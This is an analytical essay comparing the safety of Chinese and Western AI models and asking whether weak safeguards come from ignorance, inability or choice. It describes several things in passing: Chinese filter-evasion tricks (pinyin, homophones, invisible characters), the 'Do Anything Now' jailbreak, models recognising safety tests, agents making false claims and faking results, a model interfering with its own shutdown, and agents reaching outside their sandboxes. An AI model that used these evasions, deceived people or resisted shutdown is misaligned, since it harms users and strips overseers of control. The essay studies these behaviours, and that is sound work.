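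Alibaba's decision to withhold the weights looks mainly commercial. It first kept its flagship model closed in September 2025, more than a year before the draft, and kept each new one closed until at least April 2026 (Jordamøn, 2026, *The open-source runway*). It wants $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years, and selling access to its best model helps with that. Publishing weights wins users but does not pay for training, as Thorbecke argued in April in *Why China can't quit 'open' AI*. Alibaba has promised smaller open versions of Qwen4. If it removes hacking material from those too, safety will look like a larger part of its reasoning.

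Commercial secrecy cannot explain why Moonshot and Tencent cut their models' offensive cyber ability, because both promised to publish their weights. A company might still reduce its models' hacking ability to avoid being blamed for the next large attack, and buyers may prefer a supplier that does so.

The American example probably had some influence. Moonshot measured a dangerous ability before release and published the result, as the American lesson on capability tests recommends. But both companies also had warnings about their own systems. AISI and CAISI had shown in July that K3 would help with attacks, and in October Tencent disclosed trouble with its own test agents. Both companies were probably worried about misuse and also anticipating the rule, and the dates alone are not enough to separate the two motives.

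Who gets Moonshot's stronger, unfiltered version could also help show whether an export rule or fear of misuse better explains the cuts. Fear of misuse gives Moonshot a reason to withhold that version from customers inside China, but an export rule does not. If Moonshot offers it to Chinese companies while foreigners get the filtered one, the rule is the better explanation.

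## Chinese and Western models on the same tests

Moonshot's 81.0% for K3.1 Pro comes from the company's own test, so it isn't comparable to an American model's score. Comparisons on the same test are scarce because developers rarely report results on shared safety benchmarks. According to AI News, Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model with reported results on more than two of the responsible-AI benchmarks it tracks, and that GPT-5.2 was the only one with a reported StrongREJECT score. Most usable comparisons therefore come from outside researchers.

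These comparisons often mix up two questions: whether Chinese models are less safe than Western ones, and whether open-weight models are less safe than closed ones. Most leading Chinese models have open weights, while most leading American ones do not. If DeepSeek does worse than Claude on a test, the cause could be the country, the release method or both. Testers have to include open American models and closed Chinese ones to separate the two effects.

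### Seventy-two models as hospital robots

Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, put 72 models in charge of a simulated robot in a patient's room. They gave each model 270 harmful orders, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or giving one patient another patient's medicine. The model could refuse or pick from 11 robot skills, which included fetching objects and switching machines on or off. GPT-5.4 judged whether each response broke the American Medical Association's ethical principles, and the violation rate is the share that did.

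The median violation rate was 23.7% for the 26 proprietary models and 72.8% for the 46 open-weight ones. This gap isn't simply a difference between Chinese and Western models. Chinese companies dominate open-weight releases, but many of the open-weight models tested were American, as were all the proprietary ones, which came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The table shows the average violation rate for each large family of models.

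| | American | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Claude 13.5%, Gemini 28.0%, GPT 36.9% | None tested |
| Open-weight | Llama 80.7%, Gemma 64.4% | Qwen 63.4% |

Among the open model families, Alibaba's Qwen did about as well as Google's Gemma and better than Meta's Llama. Google's open Gemma models broke the rules more than twice as often as its closed Gemini models, so the gap between open and closed models exists even within one American company.

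Part of that gap may come from model size and from filters on the closed companies' services, rather than from open weights. Many of the open models were small, some with less than a billion parameters, and larger and newer open models were safer. Once Nakao and Takemoto accounted for size and release date, a model's family explained almost none of the remaining variation. This is weak evidence against an effect of nationality, because the calculation covered only four families and Qwen was the only Chinese one. The researchers could not repeat it for closed models, whose sizes are secret.

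Closed American models also failed fairly often. The safest of the 72 models broke the ethical principles on 17 of the 270 orders, the average Claude model on about 36, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, from January 2024, on about 252. None of these orders used a jailbreak. FAR.AI's leaderboard had already shown that some closed models are also easy to jailbreak.

Most model families obeyed orders to delay an emergency response or adjust a medical device more often than orders to steal supplies or smash equipment. An order to change the settings on a life-support machine sounds like ordinary hospital work. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had a similar gap in coverage for exploit work.

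A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers, perhaps to keep patient data private, cannot easily close the gap with a written instruction. When Nakao and Takemoto added two reminders to behave responsibly to the prompts of the 17 worst models, the average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. Fangcun had much more success when it specifically told DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash to allow a shutdown. General reminders may be too vague for a model to work out which orders to refuse.

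### Where Chinese models refuse more

Chinese models did better on a test of AI for schools. *ELBench* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on general knowledge, teaching and safety. The safety part included 250 requests that a model should decline and 100 jailbreak prompts, which ask the model to play a character who would comply. The table gives the results for the seven general-purpose models.

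| Model | Country | Weights | Declined harmful requests | Resisted jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | China | Open | 99.0% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | China | Open | 97.0% | 67.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | Open | 94.7% | 43.0% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | China | Closed | 61.1% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | US | Closed | 50.4% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | US | Closed | 42.0% | 54.2% |
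| GPT-5.4 | US | Closed | 39.5% | 100% |

The other two models were InnoSpark and Safe-InnoSpark, Chinese models for education. Safe-InnoSpark, which has extra safety training, declined 99.7% of the harmful requests.

The models' ranking partly reverses when the requests are jailbreaks. GPT-5.4 declined the fewest plain requests but resisted every jailbreak, while V4 Pro declined nearly all the plain requests but resisted fewer than half of the jailbreaks. The V4 Pro results agree with FAR.AI's. The reversal is only partial because Gemini did badly on both tests.

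Doubao, from ByteDance, is a Chinese model with closed weights, a kind missing from the hospital study. Its results look closer to those of GPT-5.4 and Claude than to those of the open Chinese models. On average, the four closed models resisted 86% of the jailbreaks and the three open ones 60%, a difference of 26 points. The American models resisted 81% and the Chinese ones 70%, a difference of 11 points. These averages are rough because they come from only seven models and 100 prompts, but whether a model's weights are open predicts its resistance to jailbreaks better than its country of origin does.

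### What counts as harm

The Chinese models' lead on plain requests depends partly on which requests a model must decline to score well on ELBench. Some involve privacy, crime or dangerous instructions, and most countries treat these requests as harmful. Others concern state governance, core values, or ethnic and religious matters, which Jiang and colleagues call region-specific. A Chinese school may need a chatbot that declines the region-specific requests, but American developers have little reason to train models to do so, and a school elsewhere might see the refusal as a fault.

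The Chinese models' lead was 28.9 percentage points larger on region-specific requests than on universal ones, such as those about crime and privacy. Similarly, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard had its biggest lead over foreign guard models on politically sensitive text.

The Chinese models still refused more on universal harms, so the region-specific questions do not explain the whole lead. Every model answered at least 98% of the harmless questions that only looked sensitive, so the Chinese models were not refusing everything. Part of the remaining lead may come from a difference in style, with American models redirecting a student where Chinese models decline outright. On another 250 harmful requests, ELBench rewarded models for steering the student towards something constructive, and GPT-5.4 scored 100% and Claude 98.0%.

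The overall safety score also favours models that decline, because it counts every item equally and includes two and a half times as many plain harmful requests as jailbreaks. V4 Pro scored 86.1 overall and GPT-5.4 scored 76.6, but V4 Pro's lead would shrink from 9.5 points to about 2 if the five parts of the safety test had equal weight.

### The language of the test

Testers also have to choose a language, and ways of disguising a request differ between languages. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CSSBench*, studied four tricks that people use to get forbidden words past Chinese filters:

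- spelling a word in pinyin, the system for writing Chinese in Latin letters, or using only its initials
- replacing a character with one that sounds or looks similar
- mixing in emoji, digits or English letters
- inserting invisible characters that split the word for the computer but not for the reader.

Researchers tested ten small Chinese models, none with more than 8 billion parameters, on harmful requests in plain and disguised Chinese. The safest model on plain requests lost much of its advantage on disguised ones. For Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, the attack success rate rose by 48% on average across six subjects. Tencent's Hunyuan-7B, which was much weaker on plain requests, did slightly better on disguised ones.

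The published percentages imply that Qwen3-8B gave unsafe answers to about 22% of the plain requests and Hunyuan-7B to about 39%. On the disguised requests, the figures were about 35% and 36%. Qwen3-8B's large lead on the plain test nearly disappeared on the disguised one, so a buyer who saw only one test would get an incomplete comparison. Zhou and colleagues used Alibaba's Qwen3Guard to judge the answers, which could favour Alibaba's own models, but that would not explain why Qwen3-8B lost its lead.

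Larger models have the same weakness. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) put Chinese questions to Qwen3.5, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and MiniMax M2.5, with no outside filters. Between 0.93% and 3.35% of the answers to plain questions were unsafe, depending on the model. With 21 kinds of disguise and jailbreak, the range rose to 11.68–30.05%.

The figures overstate the seriousness of some of these failures. In the most successful trick, the user hides a forbidden phrase in the first characters of several lines and asks the model to read it out. About 91% of the answers were unsafe under the researchers' rules, which count repeating harmful content as a violation. But the model only repeated what the user had written, which is less serious than explaining how to make a poison.

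The two studies show that a test in plain Chinese can make a Chinese model look much safer than it is. Neither tested a Western model or compared Chinese with English, so they don't show how GPT-5.4 or Claude would handle the same tricks. An English test misses tricks that work only in Chinese. A fair comparison would put the same requests to both groups of models in both languages, with disguises suited to each language.

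The multilingual experiment on copying o1-mini's refusals comes closer to a direct comparison because it gave several models the same harmful prompts in many languages. Before any extra training, Qwen3 was safer than Llama 3 and about as safe as Gemma 2, so the experiment does not show that Chinese models are generally safer across languages.

### Models that notice the test

Scores can also mislead if some models recognise tests more often than others. Neo Research, a safety-testing laboratory in Singapore, measured this evaluation awareness with a version of an Anthropic test that puts a model in a fictional situation threatening its goals or continued operation. According to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 recognised the test and adjusted its responses 60% of the time, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 39% and DeepSeek's V4 Pro 17%. Claude Opus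 4.5 had the highest rate, at nearly 80%.

A low score could mean that the model did not notice the test, that it noticed but behaved as usual, or that it changed its behaviour without mentioning the test in the written reasoning that testers read. V4 Pro recognised in its reasoning that a scenario was fictional and designed to test it, but it did not consistently act on this. Neo Research attributes the low score to weaker reasoning ability.

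If that is right, V4 Pro's test results may be closer to its ordinary behaviour than Claude's are, but only because the model is weaker. The Next Web reports that more capable models have consistently shown more evaluation awareness, so a more capable successor could score much higher than 17%. The 17% figure is therefore not evidence that DeepSeek did anything to make its model's behaviour more consistent.

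The scores also complicate every comparison between the two groups. If Claude behaves better than usual when it notices a test, and V4 Pro mostly doesn't, the test will exaggerate the difference between them. Nobody has measured the size of this effect. It may be small in the hospital study, where the model only has to judge a single order to push a patient out of bed, and larger in long scenarios about blackmail or shutdown.

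Clement Neo, a co-founder of the laboratory, told the South China Morning Post that Western companies such as Anthropic had invested heavily in research on this kind of risk, while Chinese companies had concentrated on capability. That may be true, but Anthropic's model had the highest score, so his results do not show that the research reduced the problem. In the announcement of a talk called *Evaluating AI That Outgrows Our Tests*, he also warns that developers' own tests "might not reflect the actual behaviour of a model once it gets deployed". This warning applies equally to the published results of OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot.

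Neo Research also tried "Do Anything Now", a three-year-old jailbreak prompt meant to make a model ignore its safety training. It worked on V4 Pro but not on Kimi K2.6 or Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max. An equally old trick had worked on Alibaba's earlier Qwen-3-Max in late 2025, so the company may have improved its defences since then. Resisting one famous prompt is only a minimum standard, since Mindgard still jailbroke K2.6 with more complex instructions.

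### Agents that lie

On 29 September 2026 Reuters published a review of more than 200 documents about agents that run on Chinese models. According to The Straits Times' *China’s AI agents can lie and scheme*, Reuters found at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which such agents deceived people, copied themselves or tested their limits. Most of the cases came from controlled experiments, many of them designed to provoke failures.

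Two of the experiments also included American models. In one, agents competed for customers' contracts in a simulated tender. Agents running on Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi models made at least one false claim in 84–88% of sessions, and American models did no better, according to Digital Trends' *Chinese AI agents are learning the same bad habits as US AI models*. When the agents tried again after learning from earlier rounds, deception rose by 12 to 20 percentage points. These figures cannot all describe the same measure for the same models, because a 20-point rise from 84% would exceed 100%.

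In the other experiment, agents had to work with broken tools and missing files. Both Chinese and American models guessed answers, faked results and made up files instead of reporting failure. The researchers say the agents had detected that the task had gone wrong, which makes this worse than an ordinary mistake. The behavior also resembles the cheating that Concordia found in the logs of DeepSeek's V4 Pro 0813.

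The Reuters review cannot show whether Chinese agents lie more often than American ones, because it collected cases of misbehaviour and would not count studies that found none. Some of the agents were also built by developers who were not Chinese. The two shared experiments are better evidence, and neither suggests a difference between the countries. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, told Reuters that these were "the same warning signs US labs are seeing, in less capable systems".

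Reuters found no evidence that a Chinese agent had independently escaped to the wider internet or evaded shutdown. That finding depends on how escape is defined, because K3 reached GitHub from Frontier Security's sandbox and the ROME agent opened a connection to an outside computer. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters that Chinese incidents might not become public. The American breaches of 2026 became known because companies and their victims disclosed them, so a longer list of American incidents could partly reflect fuller disclosure.

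### Concordia's regular comparison

One-off studies quickly become out of date, and each uses its own models and methods. Concordia AI, the Beijing consultancy that tested DeepSeek's August model, set up its monitoring platform to address this. According to *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, the platform includes models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Concordia presents it as the first platform in China devoted to catastrophic risks. Because it repeats its tests on both Chinese and Western models, it can show whether a gap between them is closing.

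In its report on the first quarter of 2026, published on 29 May, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. This trend among developers does not by itself rank Chinese companies against American ones. The report came out before GLM-5.2, K3 and the safer DeepSeek models of the summer and autumn.

Some later results fit the first half of that trend. For example, GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking in CAISI's assessment. V4.1 Flash interfered with its own shutdown in Fangcun's tests, which fits the second half.

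## Whether weak safeguards come from ignorance, inability or choice

Fangcun found that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash sometimes interferes with its own shutdown, but no test of a model can show why its developer released it with this problem. DeepSeek may not have known about it, may have lacked the means to fix it, or may have put other work first. Translated papers help a developer who doesn't know about a danger, and extra computing power helps one who lacks the means to address it. Neither does much for a developer who has decided that the work isn't worth the effort.

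### What each explanation predicts

Ignorance means the people who could fix a weakness do not know about it or how to fix it. Inability means they know both but lack the computing power, staff or control over the released model that the fix requires. Choice means they know the fix and could carry it out, but spend their effort elsewhere.

| | Ignorance | Inability | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers cited | The developer's papers omit the failure and the known defence | The papers discuss both | The papers discuss both |
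| Defences tried | None | Cheap ones only | Those that customers or officials ask for |
| Speed of repair | Fast once someone explains the problem | Slow even after a clear warning | Slow after a private warning, faster once the weakness costs money or reputation |
| After a regulator's demand | Compliance after a period of learning | Partial compliance, or withdrawal of the product | Prompt compliance, limited to what the rule covers |

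Inability and choice are the hardest to separate, because a company that is short of processors still decides how to divide them between capability and safety. They are easier to separate when the missing practice takes few resources. FAR.AI's reused jailbreak takes about fifteen minutes to try, so a lack of resources cannot explain why a company that trains a frontier model would skip it.

A company can also know something that the responsible team does not, as happened at OpenAI before the July breach. Such a failure looks like a choice from outside, but the company needs better internal communication, not different priorities.

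### How much of a barrier English is

Chinese laboratories routinely read and write English. DeepSeek published R1's safety report in *Nature*, and Alibaba published an English paper comparing its guard model with Meta's, Google's and Nvidia's. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety, on topics such as making models forget dangerous knowledge and testing them for power-seeking. Eleven research groups wrote a substantial portion of them. Moonshot's product staff may not have read any of this work, but the knowledge was available from other researchers in China.

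Leading Chinese scientists also know about the more extreme worries. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) collects statements in which they discuss "intelligence explosions" and systems that copy or modify themselves.

American findings also reach Chinese institutions within months. CAICT's January 2026 report discussed the blackmail tests of Claude Opus 4 about eight months after Anthropic launched the model. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly American safety papers appear in Chinese, and the delay probably matters little to engineers who write their own papers in English. Information may travel less easily in the other direction. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) cites the observation that Chinese AI regulation has received "comparatively little notice" abroad, although China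 was the first country to adopt binding AI rules.

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on dangerous-capability tests. Researchers fluent in both languages read 44 government and company documents, collected in April 2024, line by line in the original; 30 were Chinese. The American laboratories stated a clear need for such tests. The Chinese laboratories showed in white papers that they knew of them, and a Tencent paper referred to the American evaluations. Baichuan, another Chinese developer, reported tests of alignment and general capability but none of dangerous capabilities. Zhang and colleagues summarize the finding as Chinese laboratories acknowledging the practice but not yet adopting it systematically.

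That is evidence against ignorance, at least for Tencent. But the documents are more than two years old, and the American ones came only from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which are known for this kind of testing, so the contrast would probably have been smaller if the sample had included Meta or xAI.

Some Chinese testers also understood dangerous-capability testing differently. Siddiqui and colleagues found that CAICT's benchmark covered hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. (CAICT later renamed the category.) A content test checks whether an answer contains forbidden text, whereas a dangerous-capability test checks whether the model makes a weapon easier to build than it would be with a search engine.

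The results can differ. A model that recites a textbook passage on toxic chemicals may fail the local content test without giving a poisoner anything new. A model that works out why a batch failed may pass, because no single sentence in its answer is forbidden. A developer could therefore know the American literature, pass the local test and honestly believe it had dealt with the danger. This is the most plausible form of the ignorance explanation.

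Clear cases of developers missing a safety lesson because they hadn't read about it are hard to find. The old ChatGPT trick that worked on Qwen-3-Max may be one, but Alibaba already knew about jailbreaks, having published a guard model with a category for them only weeks earlier. Mindgard's unanswered emails to Moonshot are a more likely case, because an English message from an unfamiliar British company could easily have gone unread or reached someone who didn't pass it on.

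### Computing power, staff and open weights

The United States has limited sales of high-end AI chips to China since 2022, and Chinese developers have had to build around the shortage. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) counts safety among the areas this affects.

Some safeguards need far more computing power than others. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss involved a lot of extra training, while trying public jailbreaks on a finished model takes almost no computing power. Filters are in between, because a service has to run them on every message.

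Low prices make filters harder to afford. In early 2025 DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, according to Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*. A filter that cost 20 cents per million tokens to run would take 0.3% of OpenAI's price but 9% of DeepSeek's. A company that competes on price thus has a stronger reason to skip the filter, or to run it only when a keyword appears, as DeepSeek did with R1. The chip shortage makes filters even harder to afford, but DeepSeek set its own price.

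There is less evidence about staff. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Z.ai and Alibaba have dedicated safety teams, with Alibaba dividing the work between the Qwen team and the group's security team. ByteDance had a new safety department by mid-October 2026, according to Concordia AI. Dedicated teams can still be very small. Money does not seem to be the main limit, since investors valued Moonshot and Z.ai highly in summer 2026, but experienced safety staff may be harder to find.

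Richer companies have gaps in their safety testing as well. The Future of Life Institute found that none of the nine companies it graded had run human uplift trials on their flagship models. These controlled experiments measure how much a model increases people's ability to cause harm. Anthropic and OpenAI were among the nine, so a missing trial at DeepSeek or Z.ai is not good evidence that the company lacked the means to run one.

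Inability best explains weak safeguards on downloaded models, but developers choose to publish the weights. Siddiqui and colleagues report that Z.ai, then called Zhipu, justified this choice in its paper on GLM-130B, an early model. The paper presented broad access to language models, rather than restricted access, as a defence against their harms. Zhipu may have believed this, but the argument also suited a young company that needed users.

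### What developers gain by doing less

A developer that tightens refusals risks losing security companies, students and programmers to a more permissive rival, as Hugging Face's switch to GLM-5.2 showed. Free weights attract users who may later pay for hosting or for a stronger model.

The Chinese government pushes in the same direction. Since R1 came out, it has increasingly treated AI as a source of economic growth and encouraged its spread at home, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* reports an official target of 70% AI penetration into the economy and society within two years. It argues that provincial governments have often put such targets ahead of safety, as when they ignored environmental rules during the boom of the 1990s and 2000s. This comparison suggests a motive but doesn't show how any laboratory tests its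 models.

Developers also face little legal risk. China added an article on AI to its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. The article promises support for research and better monitoring of risks but, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, creates no new binding obligations for developers. American penalties are small. Zhang and colleagues give maximum fines of $1 million under California's law and $3 million for repeat violations under New York's, which takes effect in January 2027. But those laws also require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and Zhang and colleagues recommend the same requirement for China.

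Chinese rules are also lenient towards open models. In a *Science* article with co-authors from DeepSeek and Alibaba, Zhang and colleagues count open-source exemptions among the main features of Chinese regulation and credit the rules with an "innovation- and openness-friendly institutional environment". Both companies publish weights and benefit from the exemptions.

### What China's rules test

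| Document | Force | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI services (August 2023) | Binding | Registration and a security assessment before launch, for public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people |
| GB/T 45654-2025 (April 2025) | Recommended standard | Detailed criteria for that assessment, covering 31 kinds of risk |
| AI Safety Governance Framework (2024, updated 2025 and 2026) | Guidance | Wider risks, including weapons and loss of human control |
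| Emergency response guidelines (September 2025) | Guidance | Four levels of incident severity, and monitoring of inputs and outputs |

To pass the assessment under the Interim Measures, a company must show that its model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination, treats customers and competitors fairly, respects people's rights and is reasonably transparent and reliable. The 31 risks in the standard follow the same list. The standard sets numerical thresholds and covers a model's whole life, from the collection of training data to monitoring after launch. Zhang and colleagues conclude that China's rules mainly address harmful content and security, and do less to prevent catastrophes. A developer could apparently meet the binding requirements without testing whether its model helps someone make a pathogen.

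The regulators had considered going further. Siddiqui and colleagues note that a 2024 draft of a security standard mentioned the use of AI to create chemical or biological weapons, but a later draft left this out. They also describe a 2023 standard that calls on companies to test machine-learning systems against attackers, including those with full control of a model's internals. Anyone who downloads open weights has that control. Chinese guidance had therefore recommended, in general terms, something like OpenAI's worst-case test two years before OpenAI ran it.

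Regulators also consider what the industry can manage. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that the final rules on human-like AI dropped requirements that companies would have struggled to meet at scale, but banned virtual partners for minors. When the AI agent OpenClaw spread through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026, central regulators quickly restricted its use in state enterprises and government agencies, which protected the state's own data but required nothing of the companies that build agents.

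The Chinese government is paying more attention to AI safety. Official summaries of the main sessions at the World Internet Conference in late 2025 did not address the subject, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. By September 2026, Concordia AI reported, the AI regulator was warning about loss of control and biological risks. If these warnings become requirements and biological safeguards then improve rapidly, that would be good evidence that developers had been able to improve them all along.

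### Political censorship as a comparison

Ablove and colleagues measured what Chinese companies do when a rule is binding. In March 2025 they asked five chatbots 80 politically sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, repeating each question five times. They also decrypted the traffic between their browser and the companies' servers to see at which step a filter stopped the answer. The table gives the share of the 240 questions (80 in each language) that each service blocked at least once.

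| Chatbot | Company | Questions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu Chat | Baidu | 78% |
| Kimi | Moonshot | 49% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 37% |
| Qwen | Alibaba | 26% |
| Doubao | ByteDance | 6% |

The figures cover only filters that run outside the model. The study did not count cases where the model itself declined a question or avoided the sensitive part, so Doubao's 6% does not show that ByteDance is lax.

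All five services blocked some questions on arrival and others after the model had started to answer. When Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi or Doubao blocked a question on arrival, it did so in all five attempts. The filters on answers were much less consistent. Of the 349 questions they caught at least once, they caught only 29 every time. They also removed harmless answers. DeepSeek's filter deleted the reply to "Who is the leader of China?" in at least four of five attempts in each language.

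By early 2025, these companies were filtering both questions and answers, and they accepted false alarms to satisfy the regulator. Ablove and colleagues explain that refusal training is too unreliable for a company with a strict legal duty, so it needs a separate filter. Anthropic also concluded that refusal training needs a separate filter to stop jailbreaks. A company that can search answers for the name of China's president can also search them for anthrax, yet later in 2025 DeepSeek's and Alibaba's chatbots gave the China Media Project instructions for anthrax.

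This comparison seems to favour choice, but blocking a topic is easier than resisting a jailbreak. A political filter can block a lot with a short list of names, dates and slogans that rarely appear in ordinary work. Terms from chemistry and computer security also appear in homework, medicine and software maintenance, so dangerous requests are harder to filter, which supports inability as an explanation. Companies also have a commercial reason to choose weaker filters, because wrongly refusing a programming question may lose them a customer, while wrongly refusing a political question does them little harm.

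The study also supports the objection. Ablove and colleagues got past the filters on every blocked question by misspelling words, swapping in Chinese characters that sound alike or asking the model to substitute other words for sensitive ones. The companies had built filters that stop an ordinary user but not a determined one, even where the law was strictest. DeepSeek's V4 Pro had the same weakness on requests about weapons.

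Lack of means therefore cannot explain why a company that filters political content on its own service has no filter there for weapons. But the study does not show that the company could stop determined attackers if a regulator told it to. It also does not apply to downloaded models, which come without these filters.

### The Chinese case for binding rules

Supporters of China's approach argue that binding rules make its companies more accountable than American ones. Lingua Sinica quotes a *Nature* commentary titled "China is leading the world in AI governance" and a scientist who told the journal that DeepSeek came from "the most regulated" AI company in the world. Mint makes the similar point that many Chinese safeguards do not depend on companies' voluntary commitments.

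The American record gives this argument some support. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, and no authority could make it keep that commitment. Chinese companies cannot abandon the Interim Measures in the same way. Ablove and colleagues note that Chinese authorities reportedly ordered several AI sites to close in July 2023 because they did not meet legal requirements.

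But the companies are accountable only for what the rules cover. The Chinese industry's safety commitments of December 2024 were voluntary, and Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Concordia AI in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. Western companies break voluntary promises too. None of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published the safety framework they promised, and neither had five of the other 17 signatories. Binding rules would probably work better in both countries, but China's rules so far leave out most of the dangers that the five American lessons address.

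### The explanations applied to each developer

Ignorance does not explain DeepSeek's weak safeguards. Its technical papers reported a jailbreak rate up to three times that of comparable models, according to Lingua Sinica, and it built a filter in response. It also advises people who use its agents to restrict their permissions, isolate complex tasks and require human approval for significant actions, Mint reports. Zhang and colleagues mention a report that DeepSeek has tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills without publishing the results. If so, the gap in its documents came at least partly from a decision not to publish. Inability can't explain why DeepSeek released V4 Pro with a known jailbreak still working. That could have been a deliberate choice, but it could equally be that a warning never reached the right team.

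Alibaba had the money and knowledge to block the old ChatGPT jailbreak when it worked on the company's chatbot. A later Qwen model resisted a similar jailbreak, so either Alibaba gave the problem higher priority or its safety researchers' knowledge reached the people who run the chatbot.

In autumn 2026 Moonshot removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training while an export rule was in preparation, but a simple jailbreak still worked on the model. Choice would explain this, since no rule was pending on jailbreaks. Inability would too, because deleting training data is easier than making a model resist jailbreaks, which Google and xAI had not mastered either. Kimi's political filter shows that Moonshot already had a way to screen answers on its own service, which is a reason to lean towards choice there.

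GLM-5.2 resisted public jailbreaks without a filter, so Z.ai had the knowledge and skill to train good refusals. The model also does exploit work. Z.ai may have chosen this to help defenders, or it may have seen no way to refuse only attackers. The missing safety framework is easier to explain, because writing one takes hardly any computing power.

Among the Western developers, Mistral is the clearest case of choice, since it has publicly explained why Large 4 does exploit work. Meta could have documented its open Muse models as fully as its closed ones but did not. OpenAI left the ExploitGym runs unmonitored, and neither ignorance nor inability explains why. Once OpenAI had chosen to publish the gpt-oss weights, however, it was unable to put filters around the model.

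Evidence from inside the companies would help most with the unresolved cases. Disputes at American laboratories sometimes become public, and the Future of Life Institute lists staff dissent and complaints of retaliation at Google DeepMind. Its reviewers found little to evaluate at DeepSeek and Z.ai, neither of which has published a whistleblowing policy. Without insider accounts, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone at DeepSeek proposed testing V4 against old jailbreaks before its release, or how the company responded.
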